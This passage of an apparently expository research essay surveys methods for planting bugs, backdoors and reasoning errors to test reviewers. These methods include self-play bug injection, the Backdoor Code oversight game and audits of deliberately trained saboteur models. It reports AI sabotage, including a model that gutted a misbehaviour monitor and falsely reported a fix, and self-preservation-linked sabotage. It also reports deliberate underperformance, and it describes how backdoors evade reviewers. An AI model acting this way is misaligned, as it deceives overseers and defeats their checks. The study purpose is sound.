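| List of test files | The tests that decide whether the program is correct; the system restores them to their original form before it checks a repair |
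| Test parser | A short program that turns the output into a list of passed and failed tests |
| Bug patch | The edits that put the bug into the code |
| Test-weakening patch | The edits that delete or loosen tests so that they no longer reveal the bug |

One of the paper's examples of test weakening comes from Prophet, a forecasting library. The original test fits one model, then fits a second starting from the first one's parameters. The weakened test leaves out these starting values, so it still passes if the feature that uses them no longer works.

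The system accepts an artifact only if it meets several conditions. The listed test files must all exist in the original project and include every file the weakening patch touches. On the original code, the script must run more than a minimum number of tests, and they must pass. The bug patch must change a minimum number of files and cause a minimum number of the passing tests to fail. Some of those tests must pass again once the weakening patch is in place. The experimenters can adjust all three minimums, and raising them produces more complex bugs.

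The last condition is inverse mutation testing, which checks that the injector didn't pad the bug with irrelevant changes. The system first records which tests fail with the complete bug. Then it restores one changed file to its original version, leaves the others as they are, and runs the original tests again. If at least one failing test now passes, that file contributed to the bug. The system repeats this for every changed file and rejects the artifact if any of them didn't contribute.

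In an invented example, the injector changed files A, B and C, and three tests fail.

| State of the program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three files changed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Only A restored | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Only B restored | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Only C restored | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Restoring C makes no difference, so the system rejects the artifact. The edit to C may be harmless, or B and C may each contain a fault that breaks test 3, so that restoring only one of them doesn't help. The check can't distinguish these cases, so it discards some real bugs, which does no harm if the injector can produce plenty more.

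A more serious limitation is that it works on whole files. If the injector plants a real fault in one line and needlessly rewrites 50 other lines in the same file, the file passes. Experimenters who want the planted flaw to be the only change would have to undo the edits line by line or in small groups to see which ones matter.

The procedure also relies on the injector to write the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results, although the tests themselves come from the original project. In principle, a model could write a parser that reports a failure whenever the edited code is present. Wei and colleagues don't report anything like this, but experimenters who want evidence independent of the injector should write both files themselves.

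### Hard to repair and hard to notice

Self-play improved the model by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It also worked better than training the same model on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The bugs were therefore useful for training, but these results don't show that a reviewer would miss them. The solver never had to look for a bug without help, because it received the weakening patch in reverse, which showed the tests that the program should pass. Those tests showed what was going wrong, though not where in the code.

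When Wei and colleagues simply asked for a bug, the injector tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. It learned more when they told the injector to delete whole files or large parts of the code, and most when they mixed such deletions with reversals of past changes to the project, such as old bug fixes. A deleted file is hard for a solver to rewrite, but a reviewer would probably notice that something is missing. A wrong constant is easy to fix once a failing test points towards it, but a reviewer without the test may miss it. The bugs that were worst for training may therefore be better for an experiment on subtle flaws. Reversing old bug fixes looks promising for both purposes, since it brings back errors that real programmers once made and overlooked.

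Wei and colleagues also reuse the solver's failed repairs as parts of new bugs, which the solver then has to fix. These higher-order bugs therefore contain natural errors. The team stops after the second round because later bugs would be more likely to repeat existing ones.

### What happens to bugs that no solver repairs

The solver makes several attempts at each bug, typically eight. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed. The injector's reward is then

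- −1 if the artifact fails the checks;
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1;
- 1 − 1.8 × s if s lies between 0 and 1.

For eight attempts, this gives the following rewards.

| Successful repairs out of eight | Reward for the injector |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | −0.35 |
| 8 | −0.8 |

The formula penalises bugs that the solver never repairs. They get the same low reward as bugs that it always repairs, which is only slightly more than artifacts that fail the checks get. A bug that the solver repairs in only one of its attempts gets the highest reward in the table.

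The penalty affects more than the bugs that are truly beyond the solver, because a hard bug can go unrepaired in eight attempts by chance. If the solver repairs a bug with probability p on each independent attempt, the injector's average reward is

R(p) = 1 − 1.8 × p − 1.8 × (1 − p)⁸

The first two terms come from applying the rule 1 − 1.8 × s to every outcome. This rule correctly gives −0.8 for eight repairs, but it gives 1 for no repairs, when the injector actually receives −0.8. The last term subtracts this difference of 1.8, multiplied by the probability of no repairs, (1 − p)⁸. The average reward is highest at p ≈ 0.26, which fits Wei and colleagues' statement that the best target is around 0.2. It is negative for any bug that the solver repairs less than about 9% of the time, and is −0.28 at 5%. An injector that learned to maximise this reward would therefore avoid very hard bugs.

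The case for the penalty is that a solver can't learn from a task it always fails, and that such a task may be impossible. In this system, however, every accepted bug can be repaired by undoing the injector's edits. If all eight attempts fail, the failures reflect the solver's ability and don't cast doubt on whether the bug is real. Such a bug might be exactly what researchers studying human or AI reviewers want.

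The experimenters can still keep these bugs, which have passed every check. The penalty only trains the injector to plant fewer of them, and it apparently had little effect. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the injector only for passing the checks and ignored the solver's results, the trained model did almost as well. They suspect that a single noisy number carries too little information about what makes a bug hard.

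If experimenters reversed the penalty and rewarded the injector for bugs that nobody repairs, a sufficiently capable injector could still use strategies described in the paper's appendix. It could make the program return wrong results at random and rewrite the whole codebase so confusingly that the solver can't find the cause. This bug would be real and would defeat the solver, but it wouldn't be subtle, so experimenters would need further rules, such as a limit on the size of the edit.

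*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model to this arrangement. An injector plants bugs, a student tries to repair them, and a teacher, which doesn't change during training, tries to repair the bugs that the student doesn't always fix. The system accepts a bug after three checks. First, the original project must run and pass the target tests. Second, the edit must apply and stay within set limits. Third, the target tests must fail after the edit while other designated tests still pass. The requirement that other tests still pass, which is not in Wei and colleagues' list, rules out bugs that break everything.

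In a preliminary experiment, the student made four attempts to fix each bug, and the team analysed 63 such sets of attempts. In 47 of them, the student failed every time. The teacher, also with four attempts, fixed the bug at least once in 17 of those 47 cases. In the other 30, nearly half of the 63, neither model fixed the bug.

Liang and colleagues reward their injector only if its bug is useful for training the student. A bug counts as useful if the student always fails to repair it and the teacher succeeds in at least half of its attempts, or if the student sometimes succeeds and the teacher succeeds more often. A bug that neither model repairs gets no reward, the same as an otherwise acceptable edit that breaks no target test.

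Here the training did change the bugs, making them easier to repair. The student repaired 8.7% of the untrained injector's bugs in all four attempts, but 24.0% of the trained injector's. For the teacher, the share rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. In React Redux, a library that updates web pages when stored data changes, the trained injector deleted the lines that notify other parts of a page of a change. The teacher repaired this bug in all four attempts, but repaired the untrained injector's bug in the same library in only one of four. The student repaired each bug twice.

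Training raised the student's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%, while training with the team's own version of Self-play SWE-RL raised it to 29.1%. The method is modestly successful for training, but its reward selects for bugs that a somewhat stronger model can already repair, which is the opposite of what stand-ins for superhuman errors should be.

### What the tests leave out

A failing test frees experimenters from trusting the inserter on whether the flaw is real, provided they run the test themselves on both versions. In the notation of the previous section, P(x) is what the program returns on input x and S(x) is what it should return. Write P′(x) for the result after the edit. The tests confirm a flaw only if

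P(x) = S(x) and P′(x) ≠ S(x) for some x that the tests try.

Tests show only what the edited program does on the inputs they cover. If a model had planted the overflow bug in binary search, the usual tests would have passed, and experimenters would have taken the bug for a harmless edit.

This restriction can be severe. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) examined 29 real bugs from Python projects, and the projects' existing human-written tests caught only five. Existing tests would probably catch a larger share of planted bugs, because a real bug that they catch rarely enters such a collection. When a language model wrote new tests with access to a description of each bug and its repair, it caught 20 of the 29. So experimenters may be able to confirm many more planted bugs, though not all, if they ask the inserter for a matching test, as LAVA provides a matching input.

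Giving a model more information doesn't always help much. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models wrote tests for code that other models had generated. The tests caught at most about 30% of the faults, even when the researchers supplied inputs that trigger the faults, described the correct behaviour, and corrected the tests.

If a test from the inserter passes on the original program and fails on the edited one, the two programs behave differently, but the original isn't necessarily right. In Kiele and colleagues' dictionary-merging task, for instance, a model could change which value the program keeps for a repeated key and write a test that requires the old choice. The test would then fail on the edited program, though neither version is wrong, and someone would have to read the task to notice.

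Experimenters who trust the original program don't need written tests. They can run both versions on many inputs and compare the results, without anyone having to know the right answers. This would confirm some flaws that people can't recognise. Ordinary tests can't do that, because the programmer who writes one knows what the result should be, so people can at least see that the program has gone wrong, even if they can't follow the explanation of why. But comparing the two versions will seldom reveal a bug that appears on one input in four billion, unless the inserter supplies that input.

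A flawed program can return the right answers and still leak private data, slow down under heavy use, or be so badly organised that the next programmer is bound to break it. Liang and colleagues warn that passing tests doesn't guarantee that a repair is correct or secure, and the same is true of a program with a planted flaw.

A failing test also doesn't show that anyone would make such a mistake. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that when tests are the only check, a model that both plants and repairs bugs can drift towards planting valid but unrealistic bugs. It gets better at repairing its own bugs but worse at repairing realistic ones.

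Ordinary tests are least useful for backdoors, such as those that models plant in the Backdoor Code game, because a backdoored program behaves correctly on every input a tester is likely to try. To confirm that a backdoor exists, experimenters need the trigger input or some other proof of how the inserter built it.

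## Backdoors and sabotage confirmed by a trigger or by construction

A backdoor is a change that leaves a program working correctly on ordinary inputs but makes it go wrong on a trigger input that the inserter has chosen. An ordinary planted bug may break a test, which then confirms it, but a backdoor has to pass all the tests. If P′(x) is again what the edited program returns and S(x) what it should return, the inserter has to supply a trigger input t such that

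P′(x) = S(x) for every x that the tests try, but P′(t) ≠ S(t).

Experimenters can then confirm the flaw by running the program on t, as with LAVA's bugs, but someone still has to check that t is an input the program is supposed to handle. The definition doesn't mention intent, so the overflow in binary search also satisfies it, with t being a search near the end of a list of two billion entries. That overflow counts as a bug only because nobody put it there on purpose.

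### The Backdoor Code game

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models plant backdoors in programs and look for them. They call the model planting the backdoor Houdini and the model looking for it the Guard. The programs were 225 Python solutions to competition-level problems from APPS, a public collection of programming tasks with tests.

The inserter first lists five ideas for a backdoor. It then picks the most promising one and edits the program, and finally it names the trigger input. It wins the round if

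- the edited program passes the original tests, which the inserter has not seen;
- the edited program gives a wrong output on the trigger input;
- the reviewer does not flag the program.

The experimenters can check the first two conditions by running the program. If either fails, the inserter starts again, and after five failed runs it loses the round. If both hold, the experimenters remove the comments, in which the inserter had to explain its backdoor. They then ask the reviewer five times whether the program contains a backdoor and take the majority verdict.

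This question is less demanding than the one in the CriticGPT study because the reviewer doesn't have to describe the flaw. The three conditions also don't penalise false alarms, so a reviewer that called every program corrupt would win every round.

One of the most successful backdoors came from ChatGPT-4o, in a program about garbage disposal. The program carries leftover garbage from one day to the next. The edited version dropped the leftovers on the second-to-last day if that day's amount left a remainder of 1 when divided by a certain number. Only three of the reviewers identified this.

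A person who knew the problem would probably wonder why the second-to-last day needed its own rule. Engels and colleagues concede that their backdoors are often obvious to humans, because the backdoors only had to pass automated tests. They don't say how many are obvious. They add that real attacks can span several files or depend on how a program interacts with other software, neither of which occurs in these short programs. Only the inserter's skill hides these backdoors, whereas cryptographers build theirs around a secret key. The trigger input proves that the backdoors are real, but most of them probably belong in the top row of the table of verifiability, among the flaws that people find unaided, and so aren't stand-ins for superhuman errors.

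Fourteen models took part, and each played both roles against the others. The team ran most of its experiments between 20 February and 20 April 2025. The strongest model was ChatGPT-4o and the weakest was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. All fourteen are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the results reflect what models could do in early 2025.

### From win rates to slopes

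The team turned the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Each model gets one score as a reviewer, R, and another as an inserter, I. The probability that the reviewer wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((I − R) / 400)).

With equal scores, p is 50%. The reviewer wins 24% of rounds if the inserter is 200 points ahead, and 9% if the inserter is 400 points ahead. The team chose the scores that best fitted the observed win rates. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

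The next question is how skill at the game depends on general ability. As a measure of general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different chatbots. They acknowledge that this is imperfect, since people may prefer an answer for reasons other than the model's intelligence. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't play the game at all and the curve is flat. Above some level g₂, it can't play any better and the curve is flat again. In between, the game score rises in a straight line,

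E = E₁ + α × (g − g₁),

where E₁ is the score on the lower flat part and g is the model's general score. The slope α is the number of game points a model gains for each point of general ability. A statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters determined which parts of the curve the data for each game supported.

In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better in both roles. The inserters' performance starts lower than the reviewers', and even the strongest inserters did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers. But the inserters' performance rises faster as models get stronger. In a forum post also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team concludes that a future model could be better at planting backdoors than at catching them, if performance doesn't level off first.

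### Why stronger inserters won more often

Engels and colleagues found that stronger models more often produced a working backdoor, meaning one that met the first two conditions, but that their working backdoors were no more likely to deceive the reviewer than those written by weaker models. The steeper slope therefore doesn't mean that stronger models plant subtler backdoors.

Let v be the share of programs in which the inserter produces a working backdoor, and m the share of working backdoors that the reviewer misses. Then

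inserter's win rate = v × m.

In an invented example, a weak inserter produces a working backdoor in 20% of rounds (v = 20%) and a strong one in 60% (v = 60%), and the reviewer misses half of the working backdoors from each. The weak inserter therefore wins 10% of its rounds and the strong one 30%. The Elo formula puts them about 235 points apart, although both deceive the reviewer equally well.

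This is a reason to distrust the forecast that inserters will overtake reviewers. Since v can't exceed 100%, if m really doesn't depend on the inserter's strength, the inserters' line has to flatten once nearly every attempt produces a working backdoor. With m at 50%, an inserter with a v of 100% would only match the reviewer. For inserters to overtake reviewers, stronger models would have to start writing backdoors that are harder to detect, and these fourteen models showed no sign of that.

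They may not have had much chance to, though, because the procedure accepted the first backdoor that worked, and the inserter never learned whether a reviewer had caught it. In Kiele and colleagues' experiment, feedback made Gemini 3.1 Pro much more successful at planting bugs, and feedback from a reviewer might help just as much with subtlety.

The comparison may also be uneven because stronger models produced working backdoors in more programs, presumably including some in which weaker models failed. If backdoors in those programs were easier to spot, they could hide a real gain in subtlety. Comparing only programs in which both models succeeded would remove this problem.

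### What the 10.0% rests on

Engels and colleagues also estimate the probability that nested oversight would succeed. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes the trusted one and oversees an even stronger model, and so on up to the model people want to control. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities for each step. For Backdoor Code, they estimate an overall probability of 10.0% when the final model is 400 points of general ability above the first overseer.

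Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but each step is another chance to fail. Suppose an inserter is 300 points worse at the game than a reviewer of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. These numbers are invented, but the calculation comes from the paper.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Inserter's lead in the game | Reviewer wins one step | Reviewer wins every step |
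|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | −100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 133 | −167 | 72% | 38% |

Two steps are best here, and also over a range of gaps in Engels and colleagues' fitted lines for Backdoor Code. For larger gaps a single step is best, because the inserters' steeper line has overtaken the reviewers'.

The team calculated the 10.0% from the fitted lines, having played only single rounds of Backdoor Code. The fourteen models' general scores run from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two models were 400 points apart. The calculation assumes that the lines continue without flattening, which is doubtful for the inserters if their advantage comes from v alone. It also treats the steps as independent, but an overseer that wrongly approves a saboteur puts it in charge of the next step. The first assumption probably makes the estimate too pessimistic, and the second may make it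 too optimistic. I would use the figure only to show how the calculation works.

### Saboteurs known by their training

A trigger input confirms one flaw in one program. Sabotage by an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, often comes with no such proof, because an agent that deletes data or sets up an experiment badly could have made an honest mistake. But if experimenters have trained the model to sabotage its users, they know it is a saboteur before any reviewer looks at its work.

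Anthropic uses its Claude models to help develop their successors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's usual checks on a new model would reveal that it was trying to sabotage this work. They prepared five models for the test.

| Model | How the team made it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 Internal | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work | Benign |
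| Claude Constitution | The first model, trained further on texts based on the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude | Benign |
| CC + Q&A Sabotage | The first model, trained on subtle sabotage of coding tasks and of answers to questions | Saboteur |
| Synth docs + CC Sabotage | The first model, trained on subtle sabotage of coding tasks and on invented documents that give Claude a motive | Saboteur |
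| CC Egregious Sabotage | The first model, trained to do as much damage as possible in coding tasks | Saboteur |

To make the training examples, the researchers told a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and let it plan in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the scratchpad and trained a new model on what was left, so that it would sabotage the work without being told to.

Training can fail, just as an edit to a program can turn out to be harmless. The team therefore had a model grade the five models' work on tasks outside their training. The grader found clear sabotage, such as destruction that no mistake could explain, in the work of all three saboteurs and neither of the benign models. It found subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage in the benign models' work too.

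Experimenters know from the training which models are saboteurs, but not which of their mistakes are deliberate. These models could still be useful for studying superhuman errors, because they could ask a reviewer to tell a saboteur's work from a benign model's and score the answer without confirming any flaws. The reviewer might succeed even when no person can recognise the flaws. But it might also succeed by noticing a change in style caused by the training, so the benign models would need similar training on work without sabotage.

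In the audit, Anthropic's version of Petri, an automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), Petri uses an auditor model to invent a situation and simulate everything in it, the target model acts, and a judge model evaluates the result. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to study the reports and transcripts.

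He classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs and gave each benign model a less than 50% chance of being a saboteur. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is unlikely to be luck, although five models from the same family are a small sample.

In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a monitoring service that kept running out of memory. The service was supposed to detect signs of misbehaviour in AI systems. The model removed the detection rules and reported that it had fixed the service.

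The automated audit on its own identified only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the other two's sabotage when scoring individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid the evidence, and it didn't reach the summary. If 1% of transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.08, which is easy to overlook. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the averages harder to interpret.

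The word "overt" in the title matters because the researcher could identify two of the saboteurs without catching a subtle flaw. Both had been trained on examples of sabotage that were meant to be subtle, but some of the examples were blatant, and the models sometimes acted blatantly too. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage always looks like honest error to be much harder to catch. An auditor might then have to compare average performance over many tasks.

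If an honest model succeeds at 80% of tasks and a saboteur at 75%, an auditor needs about 1,100 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor also has to know that the audited model could reach 80% if it tried, which in practice nobody may know.

### Sabotage that nobody planted

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested whether ordinary models sabotage without any such training. Gram is a Google DeepMind system that builds on Petri and focuses on coding and research agents. It put Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive to sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs.

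The team's post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* adds that the rate reached 8% when the auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour instead of simulating the setting and watching. It says much of the misbehaviour occurred because Gemini tended to play along when it recognised a scenario as fiction, and sometimes pursued its assigned goal so eagerly that it ignored the user's unstated limits.

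Nobody had set these models up to sabotage, so someone has to judge from each record whether sabotage took place. Another model often makes this judgement, and researchers don't always check it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a related study based on Petri, compared its judge with human labels only on whether a model had remarked that it was in a test, not on how concerning the model's behaviour was. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a model judge flagged as power-seeking some behaviour that the researchers later attributed to hallucination or lack of ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had finished its task and started on the next one in a list it could see.

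False alarms matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 2% of runs contain sabotage, and that a judge catches 90% of it but also flags 1% of innocent runs. The judge then flags 2.8% of all runs, and about 35% of those flags are wrong. These error rates are invented, and Gram's may be lower, but a measured rate of 2–3% depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. In Anthropic's audit, the researchers could check the verdicts against how they had trained the models.

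Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence. Gram includes an investigator, a model that reconstructs a run in a fixed environment and changes one detail at a time. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. When the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the sabotage rate fell from 6.2% to 0.2%. The sentence acted somewhat like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted the behaviour. Across Gram's scenarios, sabotage tended to fall close to zero when the scenarios were more realistic and contained fewer nudges.

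This supports the view that the models were mostly reacting to the prompts. A reply under the post objects that a model so sensitive to certain phrases is effectively misaligned anyway, since people won't avoid all of them. Both may be right, but sabotage that a model acts out in an obvious fiction may look quite different from sabotage in real work, which matters for an experiment on reviewers.

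The same post describes a second set of tests, in which Gemini models worked on DeepMind's own safety code and had opportunities to weaken it. None of the models schemed without special prompting. The team also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hidden goals, which made it sabotage the code more often. This model was again a saboteur by construction, though through a prompt instead of training. The increase is evidence that the tests can detect sabotage, and a finding of no sabotage would mean little without such evidence.

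### Inserters that refuse or hold back

Many companies train their models not to write harmful code, so a model may refuse to plant a flaw on request. Engels and colleagues told the model inserting the backdoors that they were for an educational exercise. They left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of another game, in which a model plays an AI trying to escape its developers' control, because it refused so often.

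Refusals may be getting less common. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that models often refused to help with safety-related research in earlier rounds of its tests, but Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never did. It found no unprompted sabotage of research. When tested on whether they would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. Willingness to sabotage therefore varies even between models from the same company, and it does not necessarily match their ability.

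Refusals are easy to see. If a model refuses to plant a backdoor in 40 of 100 programs and succeeds in 30 of the others, its success rate is 30% of all programs or 50% of those it attempted. The second figure is the better estimate of its ability, unless the model refused mainly on the hard programs. An experimenter who counts refusals as failures would conclude that the model is bad at planting backdoors, when it may just be unwilling to plant them.

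A model can also accept the task and do it badly. Its training against harmful code might make it choose a weak backdoor, or it might recognise the test and underperform on purpose. In the study on realism, Claude models could usually tell simulated coding sessions from real ones, even when both began with the same user message. Researchers can't correct for withheld effort as they can for refusals, because the transcript may look just like that of a model that tried and failed. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT: Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D* (Ward et al., 2025) likewise found that monitoring models detect sabotaged code well but seem to have more trouble with deliberate underperformance.

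A weak planted flaw therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The finding that stronger models' backdoors were no more deceptive has the same limitation, because it measures how fourteen models performed when prompted, which may not be the best they could do. Engels and colleagues note that training models to behave adversarially might be more realistic than prompting them, but they could not train many of their models, which were proprietary.

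Experimenters can look for signs that a model is holding back. A model may be holding back if it plants worse backdoors than its general ability would predict, or if it finds subtle flaws in other people's programs but plants only crude ones. With more attempts, feedback or training, it may plant better flaws. None of these checks would help if every available model held back to a similar degree, because the weak flaws would then look normal.

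## Reasoning errors confirmed by their effect on the answer

Experimenters often know the final answer to a math problem, so they can use it to test whether altering a step in the argument introduced an error. If a model usually reaches the right answer when it continues from the original step, but never does when it continues from the altered one, the alteration probably introduced an error, and nobody has to read the step to establish this. Experimenters use this test because they can't run a step the way they run a program to confirm a bug or a backdoor. They also can't compare it with a list of correct steps, because many different steps lead to the right answer.

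Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *SPC* (Self-Play Critic) to train a critic of mathematical reasoning. They decided against using models to judge reasoning steps because models are biased judges. They also decided against labelling steps by hand, which takes too much work and produces labels that quickly become outdated, since newer models make different mistakes.

### Altering a step and completing the solution

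The inserter, which Chen and colleagues call the sneaky generator, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Its training material came from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 solution steps that GPT models had written and people had marked as right or wrong. The collection includes many pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that continue the same partial solution. For each pair, GPT-4 chose one of five error types (logical errors, calculation errors, misunderstood conditions, wrong rules or formulas, and wrong approaches) and explained how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one. The team fine-tuned the inserter on about 13,000 of these explanations, so it first learned to imitate natural errors that people had recognised.

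In one example, the task is to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4. Each pair of binary digits gives one base-4 digit, so 1 01 10 01 becomes 1121. The inserter wrote 11121, which is 345 in decimal rather than the correct value of 89.

The confirmation has four steps:

1. A third model, the solver, writes a step-by-step solution that reaches the right answer.
2. The inserter rewrites one randomly chosen step.
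3. The solver completes the solution N times from the original step and N times from the altered one.
4. The experimenters keep the pair only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the altered step do.

### Training the inserter against a critic

The critic starts from the same Qwen model, and Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 21,800 short critiques whose verdicts agreed with PRM800K's human labels. The critic reads the problem and the solution up to a certain step, then writes a critique of that step and a verdict. If it flags a confirmed error, it gets a reward of 1 and the inserter gets −1. If it misses the error, these rewards are reversed. The inserter also gets −1 for an edit that fails confirmation. The critic has to judge correct steps too, so it can't succeed by flagging every step.

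Chen and colleagues report how the inserter changed over two rounds of this training, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the solver.

| Inserter | Edits that misled the solver | Of these, missed by the initial critic | Of these, missed by the critic after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| After one round | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| After two rounds | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% |

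In Backdoor Code, stronger inserters won more often only because more of their backdoors worked. Here the errors also became harder for the initial critic to catch. Multiplying the two shares shows that the inserter beat that critic with 4.4% of its edits before the game and 10.2% after two rounds. Feedback from a reviewer may explain why the errors became harder to catch, since the Backdoor Code inserters got none. But the inserter improved little against the retrained critic.

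The inserter also needed feedback on whether its errors were real. When the team left out edits that had failed to mislead the solver, and so stopped penalising them, only 12.1% of the inserter's edits misled the solver after one round, a smaller share than before the game.

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on natural errors that people had labelled. Half the steps in each test were correct, so guessing would score 50%. On ProcessBench, which contains solutions from twelve models, the critic's average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had drafted the critic's training critiques, scored 75.2%. The paper gives separate results for wrong and correct steps on two other test sets.

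| Critic before and after the game | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 74.2% → 76.9% | 64.0% → 52.8% |
| Correct steps approved | 67.8% → 74.8% | 45.9% → 68.2% |
| Average | 71.0% → 75.8% | 54.9% → 60.5% |

Most of the critic's improvement on PRM800K comes from raising fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models, all of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms, and the critic catches fewer errors than before. This reduction is useful in practice. When a 32-billion-parameter solver redid the steps that the critic rejected, its score on 500 competition problems rose from 78% to 83%. But the results are weak evidence that practising on planted errors teaches a model to find subtle ones.

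### The chance that a harmless change passes

Let p be the solver's success rate from the original step. If a change is harmless and leaves this rate as it was, and the completions are independent, all N of them fail with probability

(1 − p)^N.

Chen and colleagues don't report N, so the table shows three possible values.

| Success rate p | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 in 256 | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
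| 50% | 1 in 16 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 25% | 1 in 3.2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

The lower rows matter because a step with a true success rate below 75% can still have a measured rate of 75% or more. With N = 4, a step with a true rate of 50% gets at least three successes 31% of the time. But to pass, a harmless change needs a lucky result with both the original step and the altered one. The product of the two probabilities is at most 2.3% for N = 4, whatever p is, and less than 0.1% for N = 8. If 21.5% of all edits pass, as with the first inserter, at most about 11% of the confirmed errors would be harmless changes for N = 4, and about 0.4% for N = 8. A modest N would therefore be enough if the assumptions hold.

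### Completions that fail together

Completions of the same text are independent if the solver samples each one separately. If the sampling has little randomness, they may be nearly identical, and N failures then give little more information than one.

The more serious problem is that all N completions start from the same altered text. A step can be correct and still mislead the solver, for instance through unusual notation. If the solver's success rate after a harmless change, q, varies from one change to the next, the share of harmless changes that pass the 0% test is the average of (1 − q)^N, which is larger than the formula gives for the average q. For example, if 98% of harmless changes leave q at 75% but 2% make the solver fail every time, about 2% of harmless changes pass the test at N = 8. That is more than a thousand times the figure in the table, and running more completions can't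 bring it below 2%.

Small models, at least, are easy to lead into error. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* that Qwen3-8B solved 84.9% of a set of school maths problems but only 53.6% after mild changes to the questions. The size of such drops is uncertain. Another model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, solved 39.2% of all the changed problems but only 25.6% of those whose original versions it had always solved, which is odd because those should be easier.

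To measure this source of error, experimenters could run a control in which they rewrite some steps without introducing a mistake, put them through the same procedure, and measure what share are confirmed as errors. That share estimates the false-confirmation rate for changes of this kind without assuming independence. A second solver would also help, to the extent that the two models have different weaknesses.

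### What the two thresholds leave out

The verification selection effect usually arises because a person has to confirm each flaw. Here the solver confirms them instead, so its abilities determine which errors enter the experiment.

The 75% threshold requires the solver to be able to finish the problem from the original step. Chen and colleagues also drop every problem that the solver failed in all four trial attempts. About 90% of their training data comes from problems the solver got right in one or two of the four attempts.

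The 0% threshold excludes any error that the solver repairs even once. If the solver repairs an error in 10% of completions, the error passes with probability 0.9^N, which is 66% for N = 4, 43% for N = 8 and 19% for N = 16. A larger N therefore excludes more harmless changes but also more real errors.

The initial critic, a model of only 7 billion parameters, caught 79% of the first inserter's confirmed errors, even though the solver had never recovered from them. A model continuing a text tends to accept what is already there, whereas a critic is instructed to question it. A solver's failure to recover is therefore good evidence that an error affects the answer, but not that it is hard to find.

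The method also misses invalid steps that don't change the answer. A solution may divide by a quantity that could be zero and still reach the right answer. Chen and colleagues take the steps they treat as correct in the training data from solutions with the right answer, so some of these steps may be invalid too. If the critic objects to one of those, it loses a point.

### Rewarding recovery

Chen and colleagues have no use for errors that a solver notices and repairs, but Li and colleagues want more of them. Their method, Guided Adversarial Self-Play, trains a model to recover from errors that the same model plants in its reasoning. They applied it to four open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

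They start from 7,500 maths problems and keep those that the model solves in all four attempts, so that a later failure is probably due to the planted error. They cut one of the model's correct solutions at the beginning or after a quarter, a half or three quarters of its length. The model, acting as the inserter, then rewrites roughly the next tenth of the solution. They prompt it to edit lightly, keep the same style and make at least one mathematical statement false, preferably by changing an existing number. Finally, the model continues from the altered passage and receives a reward of 1 if its answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the inserter receives the reward of 1 instead.

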